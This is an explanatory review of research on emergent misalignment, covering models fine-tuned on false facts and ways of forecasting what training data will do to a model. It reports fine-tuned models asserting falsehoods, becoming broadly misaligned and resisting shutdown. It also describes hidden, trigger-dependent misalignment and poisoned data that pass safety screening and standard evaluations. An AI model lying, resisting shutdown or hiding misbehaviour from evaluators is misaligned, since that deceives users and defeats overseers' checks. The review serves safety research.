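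Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured what the original model believed by giving it multiple-choice questions with six options: the correct answer and one answer from each grade. They recorded the probability of each option, rotating the options through all the letters so that a preference for one letter wouldn't distort the result. The less the original Qwen3.6-27B believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them, and its misalignment rate passed 60% in mathematics. Within each subject, disbelief and misalignment had a correlation above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute, though each correlation covers only a handful of datasets. Versions of the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B gave similar results.

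Within each subject, projecting the data onto the dishonesty, overconfidence or machiavellianism direction would have given a useful warning. The projections used activations from Qwen2.5-7B, while the main training runs used the larger Qwen3.6-27B, so the signal doesn't seem specific to one model.

But answers that are more wrong are also more absurd, so this experiment can't show that disbelief causes the misalignment. A model might learn from absurd answers that it is playing a joker or a saboteur, whatever it believes about the sums. Larger errors also don't always do more harm, since subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A better test would keep the false claim the same and change only how firmly the model disbelieves it.

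### One false fact, two datasets

For their second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original Qwen3.6-27B clearly treated as true. The other eight concerned events after the model's training data ended, so false versions of them would not have contradicted anything it had learned. The 12 include the result of the Brexit referendum, Germany's legalisation of cannabis and facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean.

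They wrote 120 questions per fact that don't presuppose either version. Those on Brexit include what changed for the UK after the referendum and whether a phone plan with EU roaming covers a trip from London to Paris. The model answered the questions under one of two kinds of system prompt:

- The instructed prompt told the model that it answers questions on this topic incorrectly. It supplied the false claim, such as that Remain won and Britain never left the EU, and told the model never to acknowledge that the claim is false.
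- The immersive prompt described a world in which the false claim is true, with the consequences that followed, and told the model that it knows the claim to be true.

A control dataset contained the true version. The researchers again deleted the system prompts before fine-tuning, so the training data included the answers but not the instruction or the story used to generate them. After training on either false dataset, the model answered questions about the fact with the false version.

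On Betley and colleagues' questions, the instructed dataset caused more misalignment than the immersive one for all 12 facts. On the Institute's questions, it did so for 11, and the two datasets tied on mitochondria. If the framing made no difference, the chance of the instructed dataset causing more misalignment for all 12 facts would be 1 in 4,096. The gap was large for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, but almost zero for three of the other facts.

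### What screening found before training

Content filters would have let both datasets through. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues screened the data for seven of the 12 facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, scoring answers for harm, flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged over 75% of the answers in datasets of bad medical and risky financial advice, so they can detect openly harmful answers. Llama Guard also flagged 49% of the answers in a dataset of prudent financial advice, which suggests that its flags depend partly on the topic.

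The two false datasets did differ in wording. A classifier that used only word counts correctly identified an answer's dataset 89% of the time. When the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy fell to 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. It had mostly learned wording specific to each fact, which wouldn't help a developer screen data about a new fact.

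Both false datasets had higher projections through the original model than their true controls on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But averaged over the seven facts, the two false datasets had similar projections on all eight traits, including evil.

Comparing individual facts does show some differences. The instructed dataset had a higher projection on sycophancy for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. It was also higher on dishonesty for every fact, but the difference was statistically clear for only four. The immersive dataset tended to have higher projections on evil and callousness, even though it was less harmful, and was clearly higher for three facts on each trait.

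A developer who had chosen sycophancy would therefore have ranked all seven pairs correctly, but would have had no obvious reason to choose it in advance. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that the result reflects their own prompt, because a model told to assert a claim without qualification is already complying. The projections seem to be a clear sign that both datasets are false, but at most a weak sign of which one is worse.

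### Surviving belief

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a much closer match between misalignment and the model's beliefs after training. They ran new statements of the true and false versions of each fact through the trained model and scored them with a truthfulness probe. They then calculated:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts, and dividing by it puts all the facts on one scale. Suppose statements that Britain left the EU score 3 on average, statements that it stayed score 1, and s is 0.5. The surviving belief is then (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4, so the model still represents the true version as much truer than the false version it has learned to state. If training had brought both averages to 2, the surviving belief would be 0. A negative value means that the false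 version now scores higher.

Models with a higher surviving belief were more misaligned. For the instructed datasets, the correlation across facts was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the Institute's. The 0.96 seems to exclude Pluto, because the paper later repeats the figure with Pluto excluded. Pluto was an outlier that made the model more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. For the immersive datasets, the correlation was 0.80, also without Pluto. Most models trained on immersive data had a negative surviving belief, so by the probe's measure the false version had replaced the true one.

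The researchers attribute misalignment to internal inconsistency, in which a model learns to assert something that it still represents as false. This can't fully explain the gap between the datasets, because among models that retained their original beliefs to the same degree, those trained on immersive data were still less misaligned than those trained on instructed data. Perhaps answers that a model writes when instructed to be wrong carry subtle traces of that instruction, much as the panda dataset carried a preference that a reader couldn't see.

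A developer can run the same probe before training, but it then measures the model's prior belief in the true fact. For any one fact, that belief is the same whichever dataset they plan to use, so they can't use it to predict which dataset will do more harm. Measuring how much of the belief survives training requires the trained model's activations. The probe could still be a useful check on a finished model before release.

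### Why the projection misses the difference

The projection reflects that the data are false, but it doesn't measure whether the model will come to believe them. Before training, Qwen3.6-27B represents Britain as having left the EU. Both false datasets contradict that belief, so it isn't surprising that they shift the original model's activations in similar ways. But whether a statement is dishonest depends on what the speaker believes, and fine-tuning can change what the model believes as well as what it says.

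Suppose each dataset contains 1,000 answers that rely on a Remain victory. If the first 200 immersive answers convince the model that Remain won, the other 800 no longer train it to say things it thinks are false. If the instructed answers never convince it, all 1,000 train it to say things it thinks are false. A projection through the original model would give both datasets much the same score, because it doesn't account for changes in the model's beliefs during training. Real training is more gradual, but the same problem would arise.

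The idea that training data are evidence about the assistant's character leads to the same prediction. Saying that Remain won is evidence that the assistant would behave badly elsewhere only if it knows the claim is false, because then it is lying rather than sincerely mistaken.

Another direction might predict the effects better, but it would have to track how convincing the answers are to the model, for example whether they form a consistent account. None of the eight persona vectors was built to do that.

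The graded datasets don't fit this explanation as well. After training on them, the models still gave more probability to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. But as the training data became more wrong, the truthfulness probe separated correct answers from the trained kind of wrong answer less well. By the probe's measure, belief in the truth fell while misalignment rose, the reverse of the result for single facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues treat the disagreement between the two measures as another form of internal inconsistency. They may be right, but high surviving belief, as the probe measures it, accompanies misalignment in only one of the two experiments.

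Training on falsehoods may also blur a model's distinction between true and false in general. The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on documents about one false fact at a time, then probing plain statements about other subjects. Before training, the probe's average probability of truth was 0.88 higher for true statements than for false ones. Training on each of three false facts reduced this gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Neutral dialogue about booking trips left it at 0.88, but mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood isn't the only possible cause. Training on thousands of wrong answers across a whole subject could plausibly blur the distinction more than training on one false fact, which would lower the probe's score even if the model didn't come to believe any particular error.

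### How deeply models believe implanted facts

A truthfulness probe gives only one kind of evidence about what a model believes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) also tests whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks and defends it under pressure. The paper compares three ways of implanting 24 false facts, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights that store a fact, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted.

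Prompting and document training both led models to use the false facts in indirect reasoning. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used that temperature to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. When a second model argued against the false facts, prompted models often gave them up, while models trained on documents usually kept believing them. The direct edits performed poorly throughout.

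The standard truth probes didn't detect this difference in robustness. For most kinds of fact, both prompted and document-trained models represented the false version as true and the real one as false. A negative surviving belief could therefore reflect a shallow change that questioning would undo. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' immersive models may believe the false facts less firmly than the probe results suggest.

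Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe, training it on a model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts to look for any direction that separates truth from falsehood. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were about events near or after the end of the model's training data. Even this probe doesn't settle what a model believes, because it may have relied partly on quirks of the generated documents, which use more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

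Belief can also vary with the question. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning changes a fact, a model can accept both the old and new answers as correct while writing only the new one. A surviving belief near zero might mean that the model accepts both versions or neither, and a single difference between scores can't show which. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that researchers can't assume a model believes an implanted fact just because they trained it to.

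On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false version of a fact explained about 60% of the variation in how well document training implanted it, across the 24 facts. A developer could use this probability before training to identify false facts that are likely to be hard to implant. It wouldn't distinguish the instructed dataset from the immersive one, because both assert the same fact.

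How the data present a fact also affects how deeply the model believes it. When Slocum and colleagues replaced varied documents with paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the fact much less in indirect reasoning. So answers drawn from a coherent story could plausibly implant a belief more deeply than answers that merely assert a claim. The result also suggests that varied documents might reduce misalignment further than the immersive answers did, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues haven't trained on such documents.

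Other ways of measuring belief have similar problems. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as true. They then translated its middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". New false facts in the prompt produced about as few of these terms as true facts did. Yet the model gave up those false facts more readily under questioning than models that were each trained on documents about one of them, so a lack of internal signs of falsity doesn't guarantee a firm belief.

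Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments complicate the link between disbelief and misalignment. Their emergently misaligned Llama-3.3-70B defended false claims 56% of the time when a user questioned them, and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Models fine-tuned to speak as historical figures did so 14% and 35% of the time, respectively, with claims their characters would have believed. Misaligned models therefore seem to believe some of the falsehoods they state, especially hateful ones about history. But these beliefs might result from the misalignment, in which case surviving belief in the training facts could still be its cause.

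The models trained to role-play historical figures are a harder case for the theory. They learned to state things that they continued to represent as false, so they should be misaligned if internal inconsistency is enough to cause misalignment. But playing Darwin is an innocent reason to talk about the aether, just as teaching a security class is an innocent reason to write insecure code. If these models turned out to be well aligned, it would suggest that training a model to state things it represents as false causes misalignment only when the data contains no innocent reason for stating them.

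### How far the result goes

The correlations between surviving belief and misalignment are strong but imprecise. If the 12 facts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.35 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.77, and about 0.85 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.96 that excludes Pluto. Excluding the one clear exception makes the relationship look stronger than it is, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which facts to exclude.

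The experiment also didn't vary surviving belief independently of other factors. The facts a model knows best may be those whose denial sounds most absurd, so absurdity could explain part of the apparent effect of surviving belief. Comparing two datasets for the same fact removes much of that problem, but the datasets differ in wording as well as in how well they convince the model. Researchers could separate these two differences by first training a model on documents that make the false fact believable, then fine-tuning it on the instructed answers. If inconsistency causes the misalignment, the same answers should then produce much less of it.

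Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. Full fine-tuning largely removed the effect of insecure code in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, and it might also change how readily a model adopts a false fact. The graded experiments cover the Qwen and Gemma families, but the main single-fact results come from Qwen3.6-27B alone.

The immersive models may also be more misaligned than their lower misalignment rates suggest. Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment suggests that an immersive model might answer the standard questions acceptably and still misbehave in conversations about Brexit.

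A model that represents Leave as the winner but says Remain won is being dishonest about Brexit by most definitions. The study didn't measure lying, so it doesn't show whether the model also becomes more willing to lie about other things.

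## How projection compares with other ways of forecasting

Persona projections couldn't separate the instructed datasets from the immersive ones, so a developer might look for a better method. The easiest alternative is to read the data and guess. A developer can also ask a language model for a forecast, compare features inside the model, or train a small model as a trial run.

### Reading the data

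In *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and language models can forecast a dataset's effects by reading it. They collected 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour outside the dataset's own subject. Each has about 150 requests and answers and increases at least one of eight behaviours in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. These behaviours include threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

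In the test, 21 machine-learning researchers each read eight of 64 datasets and chose, from a list of eight behaviours, one that each dataset would increase. They were right in 63% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% on the same datasets. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets increase several of the listed behaviours and Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct.

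Much of GPT-5.6's score comes from one common answer, resisting shutdown, a behaviour that 67% of the datasets in the test caused. In 57% of trials, GPT-5.6 named the behaviour that the team had targeted, and in the rest it usually named resisting shutdown. Giving that answer every time, without looking at the datasets, would have scored 67%, which is higher than the researchers' score.

Ye and colleagues think this side effect is common because the original model often answers questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning makes it more willing to engage. If so, harmless data might have the same effect, and a correct answer might reveal little about the dataset. GPT-5.6 still did better than the researchers when only the targeted behaviour counted, scoring 57% to their 21%, where chance is 12.5%. Larger models didn't reliably do better than smaller ones.

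These scores probably understate how well reading works on ordinary data, because the team looked for datasets whose effects are hard to guess. Three versions of GPT-5.6 all missed the targeted behaviour for 20% of the datasets in the whole collection. But the test is also generous in that every dataset has a side effect, so it can't measure how often a reader would raise a false alarm about a harmless one. A developer who screens mostly harmless data needs to know that rate too.

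Training data can pass a thorough safety audit and still misalign a model, as Zershaaneh Qureshi notes when introducing a 2026 interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers who first reported emergent misalignment.

### Whether the effect belongs to the data or the model

A reader who sees only the data can forecast the shift only if the data affect different models in much the same way. Ye and colleagues trained five other open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the targeted behaviour rose significantly in all five models. This share ranged by behaviour from 55% for advice about drunk driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona.

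Datasets whose effects are hardest to predict from reading them transfer less well between models. Of the datasets whose effect all three versions of GPT-5.6 predicted correctly, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those whose effect none of the versions predicted. Some of the effects that readers miss therefore seem to depend on the particular model, and this is where a method that uses the model's own activations can add the most.

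The high rate of transfer also suggests forecasting a dataset's effect in a different way, by training a small model on it first. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 150 examples takes little compute, and 82% of the datasets had the same effect on a model eight times larger. However, the collection contains only datasets that had already worked on the small model, so it leaves out any data that would affect a large model but not a small one. Missing such data is the error a developer would fear most. The effects were also often modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training.

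### Asking a language model for a forecast

Chen, Lee and colleagues built the broadest test of forecasts so far, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models and 32 datasets. Their best forecaster, with an AUROC of 0.801, relies on a language model to read the data.

That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6's 86%, because the datasets, the questions and the scoring all differ. Chen, Lee and colleagues' scoring is more useful to a developer in one respect, because it discounts the rises that harmless fine-tuning normally causes, so a forecaster gains little by naming a side effect common to almost any training. Their forecaster's signals also flagged problematic training examples that a classifier built on a frontier model had missed. They think many failures from ordinary fine-tuning can be forecast, but not yet reliably enough to guide the selection of training data.

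Reading the training data sometimes fails completely. In the experiment with hidden preferences for pandas and Ronald Reagan, Wang, Xu and colleagues also searched the data for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, and neither method found anything in any of the four datasets. This isn't surprising, since people and language models had already screened the data to remove anything related to the targets. Adding the data's average activation to the original model produced a signal, even when the average came from only four examples.

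The size of that signal was also unreliable in a second model, Qwen2.5-32B. Answers naming the panda rose from 1.6% to 63.4% after training, while the forecast was 23.2%. Answers naming New York City barely changed, from 15.2% to 17.4%, while the forecast was 38.6%. A developer using these forecasts would have worried more about the dataset that had almost no effect. The method also needs the right test question, since someone who didn't think to ask about favourite animals wouldn't have found the shift towards pandas.

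Another approach is to put some of the training examples in a model's prompt and then ask it an unrelated question. The model might answer as it would after training on them, without any change to its weights. The blog post *Training model to predict its own generalization* considers this as a starting point but rejects it for unrelated questions. Emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not when the same kind of examples are only in the prompt, so the method would wrongly predict no misalignment.

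### Screening features in the data

*Anatomy of Post-Training* uses feature screening, which doesn't require choosing a direction in advance. For preference data, the researchers run the preferred and rejected answers through a sparse autoencoder and use a statistical test to find the features that differ most between them.

They applied the method to Dolci, a public preference dataset used to train the Olmo models, and found that training on it makes a model easier to jailbreak. Nobody designed Dolci to have this effect, so this success is more realistic than most tests with deliberately bad data. The blog post *Where do LLM values come from* reports a consistent result for Olmo-3-7B, in which preference training strengthened values such as luxury and weakened values related to safety, partly undoing the effect of earlier fine-tuning.

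Knowing which feature is at fault also lets a developer change the training. One option is to subtract the feature's score s from the reward r that training maximises:

new reward = r − λs

If an answer has a reward of 5 and an overconfidence score of 2, and λ is 0.5, the new reward is 4, so the model gains less from sounding overconfident. The researchers tested this and three other corrections on Llama-3.1-8B after planting traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality in 5% of the training examples. The corrections generally reduced the traits a lot, but removing the tokens that carried a trait worked less reliably for diffuse traits. Because the researchers planted the traits themselves, these tests show whether a known problem can be corrected, not whether the screening would have found it.

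The screening needs pairs of answers, which ordinary fine-tuning data don't include. A developer could pair each training answer with the model's own answer, as the projection difference does, but the features would then also reflect differences in length and style.

### How close the data's features are to toxic ones

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose a forecast based on the angles between features. A model represents more features than it has activations per token, so the features' directions have to overlap. If training pushes the activations by an amount α along the direction d for insecure code, the strength of another feature with direction t changes by about:

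change ≈ α(t · d)

Training on one feature also raises features with similar directions. With α = 2, a toxic feature with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to d would rise by 0.4, and one with a similarity of 0.05 would rise by 0.1.

To test this, the team found the 100 features that best separated insecure code from secure code and the 100 that best separated toxic text from harmless text. They then measured how similar the two groups were. In all five models, the insecure-code features were closer to the toxic features than the secure-code features were. The results for insecure code were:

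| Model | Similarity to toxic features | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.139 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.168 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.303 | 35 |

Within the Gemma family, models with greater similarity are more misaligned. This pattern does not hold across families, since Llama has the highest similarity but gives fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. A threshold that works for one family could easily fail for another, as with the loss test in the 32B and 7B versions of Qwen.

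The measure did better at comparing datasets in a single model. In Gemma-2-2B, similarity was 0.209 for insecure code, 0.254 for bad health advice, 0.270 for bad career advice and 0.280 for bad legal advice. The numbers of misaligned answers were 97, 297, 419 and 347 respectively, so only career and legal advice were in the wrong order. This is encouraging, but it covers only four datasets. The measure also resembles a projection difference with correct answers as the baseline, because both depend on the angle between what is distinctive about the data and a direction for bad behaviour. It probably shares some of the projection difference's weaknesses.

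Minegishi and colleagues also used the features to filter a mixture of secure and insecure code before training Gemma-2-2B. Removing the half closest to the toxic features cut the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing the half that a language model judged worst cut it to 59, while removing a random half left it at 84. The first two filters performed about equally well, and there may have been little room for either to do better, because training the same model on secure code alone had produced 56 misaligned answers. The feature-based filter preserved more of the model's ability to predict insecure code, which suggests that it removed different examples than the language model did.

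The evidence is correlational, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't move the features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed.

### Projection tested against other methods

The nearest thing to a head-to-head test is in *Where do LLM values come from*, which compares three ways of predicting how training changes a model's values. The outcome is a ranking of 265 values, based on the model's answers to almost 44,000 questions that each involve an implicit choice between two of them. The researchers gave each training example one of three representations:

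- the difference in activations between the training answer and the model's own answer, as in the projection difference (for preference data, between the preferred and rejected answers)
- the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations
- the difference between text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning

They averaged each representation over the dataset, projected the average onto a vector for each value and ranked the values by the result. Then they compared the ranking with the actual changes after training. Most correlations were positive. Activations gave the most consistent signal overall and did better on preference training, but text embeddings did better on ordinary fine-tuning.

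The exception, and the most interesting result for emergent misalignment, came from training on buggy code, which lowered some of the model's safety-related values. The embeddings represented only harmless-looking coding requests and couldn't predict this drop, while the activations gave a moderate correlation. The model's activations therefore held information about the code beyond its surface meaning.

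But the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive", and the model's tendency to refuse requests could explain much of the success. Many of the values rise and fall with that tendency, so a method that only detected whether a dataset encourages refusal would get much of the ranking right. Naming one common side effect improved GPT-5.6's score in a similar way. The researchers found that projection sometimes did better than refusal alone could explain, but not always.

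They also warn against interpreting a single projection. A value vector can have a large generic component that almost any dataset would align with, so a positive projection doesn't mean that the value will rise. They therefore compared only the order of the values and didn't predict the size of any change. Their method didn't predict how openly misaligned the Llama models trained on bad advice would become.

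Projecting only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which would further reduce the already small amount of compute the method needs. This works when the signal is spread through the data, but it could miss a small amount of contamination. If 1% of a 6,000-example dataset is bad advice, a random sample of 60 examples will more often than not contain none of it. Hu and colleagues found that 1% contamination was enough to make models lie more.

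No published study seems to have compared projection onto a dishonesty direction with a language model's reading of the same datasets. Until someone does, a developer has to choose partly by what each method requires:

| Method | Access to the model | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the data | None | A list of behaviours, or an open question |
| Text embeddings | Sampled answers only | Example answers for each trait |
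| Projection difference | Activations | A direction for each trait |
| Adding the data's average activation | Activations | Test questions and a strength |
| Feature screening | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | Preferred and rejected answers |
| Closeness to toxic features | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | Matched good data and toxic text |
| Trial run on a small model | None | Test questions and a small open model |

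Of the methods in the table, only reading and trial runs can be done without the model the developer plans to train. Reading also makes sense as the first step because it can suggest which traits to project onto.

### Whether similar directions move together

A developer who has only a few directions might hope to infer other changes from them. If a dataset projects strongly onto the sycophancy direction, and that direction is similar to the one for dishonesty, the developer might expect dishonesty to rise too. Ong, Sim and colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) by steering three open models along about 50 directions each and scoring the effect on 67 behaviours.

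Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed significant side effects, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Random directions had almost no effect. But cosine similarity between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in how strongly one behaviour affected another, and the best of several refined versions explained 23% (a correlation of roughly 0.48). The best version also differed between models, and identifying it requires measuring the side effects first.

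Part of the problem is that the similarity of A to B is always the same as that of B to A, but steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Any measure of similarity must get at least one of these effects wrong. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

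Ong and colleagues did better by estimating what happens to a direction as it passes through the model. They learned a map T from ordinary text that predicts how a push at one layer appears a few layers later, and trained a probe w for each behaviour at the later layer. Their forecast for the effect of A on B is:

effect of A on B ≈ w_B · T(v_A)

Suppose A's steering direction, v_A, and its probe are both (1, 0), and B's are both (0, 1). If T turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1), the forecast effect of A on B is 0.5 and that of B on A is −0.5, although the two directions have a similarity of 0. The method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged.

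The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour affected, whichever direction the team steered along. Some behaviours shift easily, as resisting shutdown seems to in Ye and colleagues' data. A single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects.

These results come from steering, and fine-tuning can change a model in ways that adding one direction can't. They are still evidence against using similarity between directions as a substitute for projecting onto the direction of interest. A developer who cares about dishonesty should project the data onto a dishonesty direction rather than assume that a low score on a related trait rules it out. The same caution applies to checks against a model's refusal direction, since steering could still change refusal when similarity to that direction was low.

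### When a forecast looks right and is wrong

Researchers usually check a forecast by asking the trained model a fixed set of questions. If those questions miss the misbehaviour, a forecast of low risk will look correct. Dubiński and colleagues show that this can easily happen when bad data are mixed with good data, as they would be in most real training.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. On the standard questions, even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. The team then added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, so that the questions looked more like the training data. The rates for the two models with this prompt were:

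| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

If a developer had projected these mixtures onto a direction where each insecure example scored 1 and each chat example scored 0, the average would be 0.2 for the first mixture and 0.9 for the second. A forecast of low risk for the first mixture would pass the standard test, but the model would still misbehave in more than a fifth of its answers when a prompt resembled code. The forecast would also greatly exaggerate the difference between the mixtures, because GPT-4o's rate of misbehavior hardly changed. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares.

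The trigger can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Later training can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. The models passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported quick recoveries after 120 good examples, but they may have measured only the misalignment that appears without a cue. Inoculation has a similar weakness, because prompts that resemble the inoculating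 statement can bring the misalignment back even when they mean the opposite.

The projection difference can't predict where misbehaviour will appear, because its derivation removes the test prompt from the formula. A language model that reads the data could in principle do so, for example by detecting that every poisonous recipe contains fish and suggesting test questions about the sea. Whichever forecast a developer uses, the tests after training should include prompts that resemble each part of the training data, because otherwise they may miss the method's failures and lead the developer to trust it.
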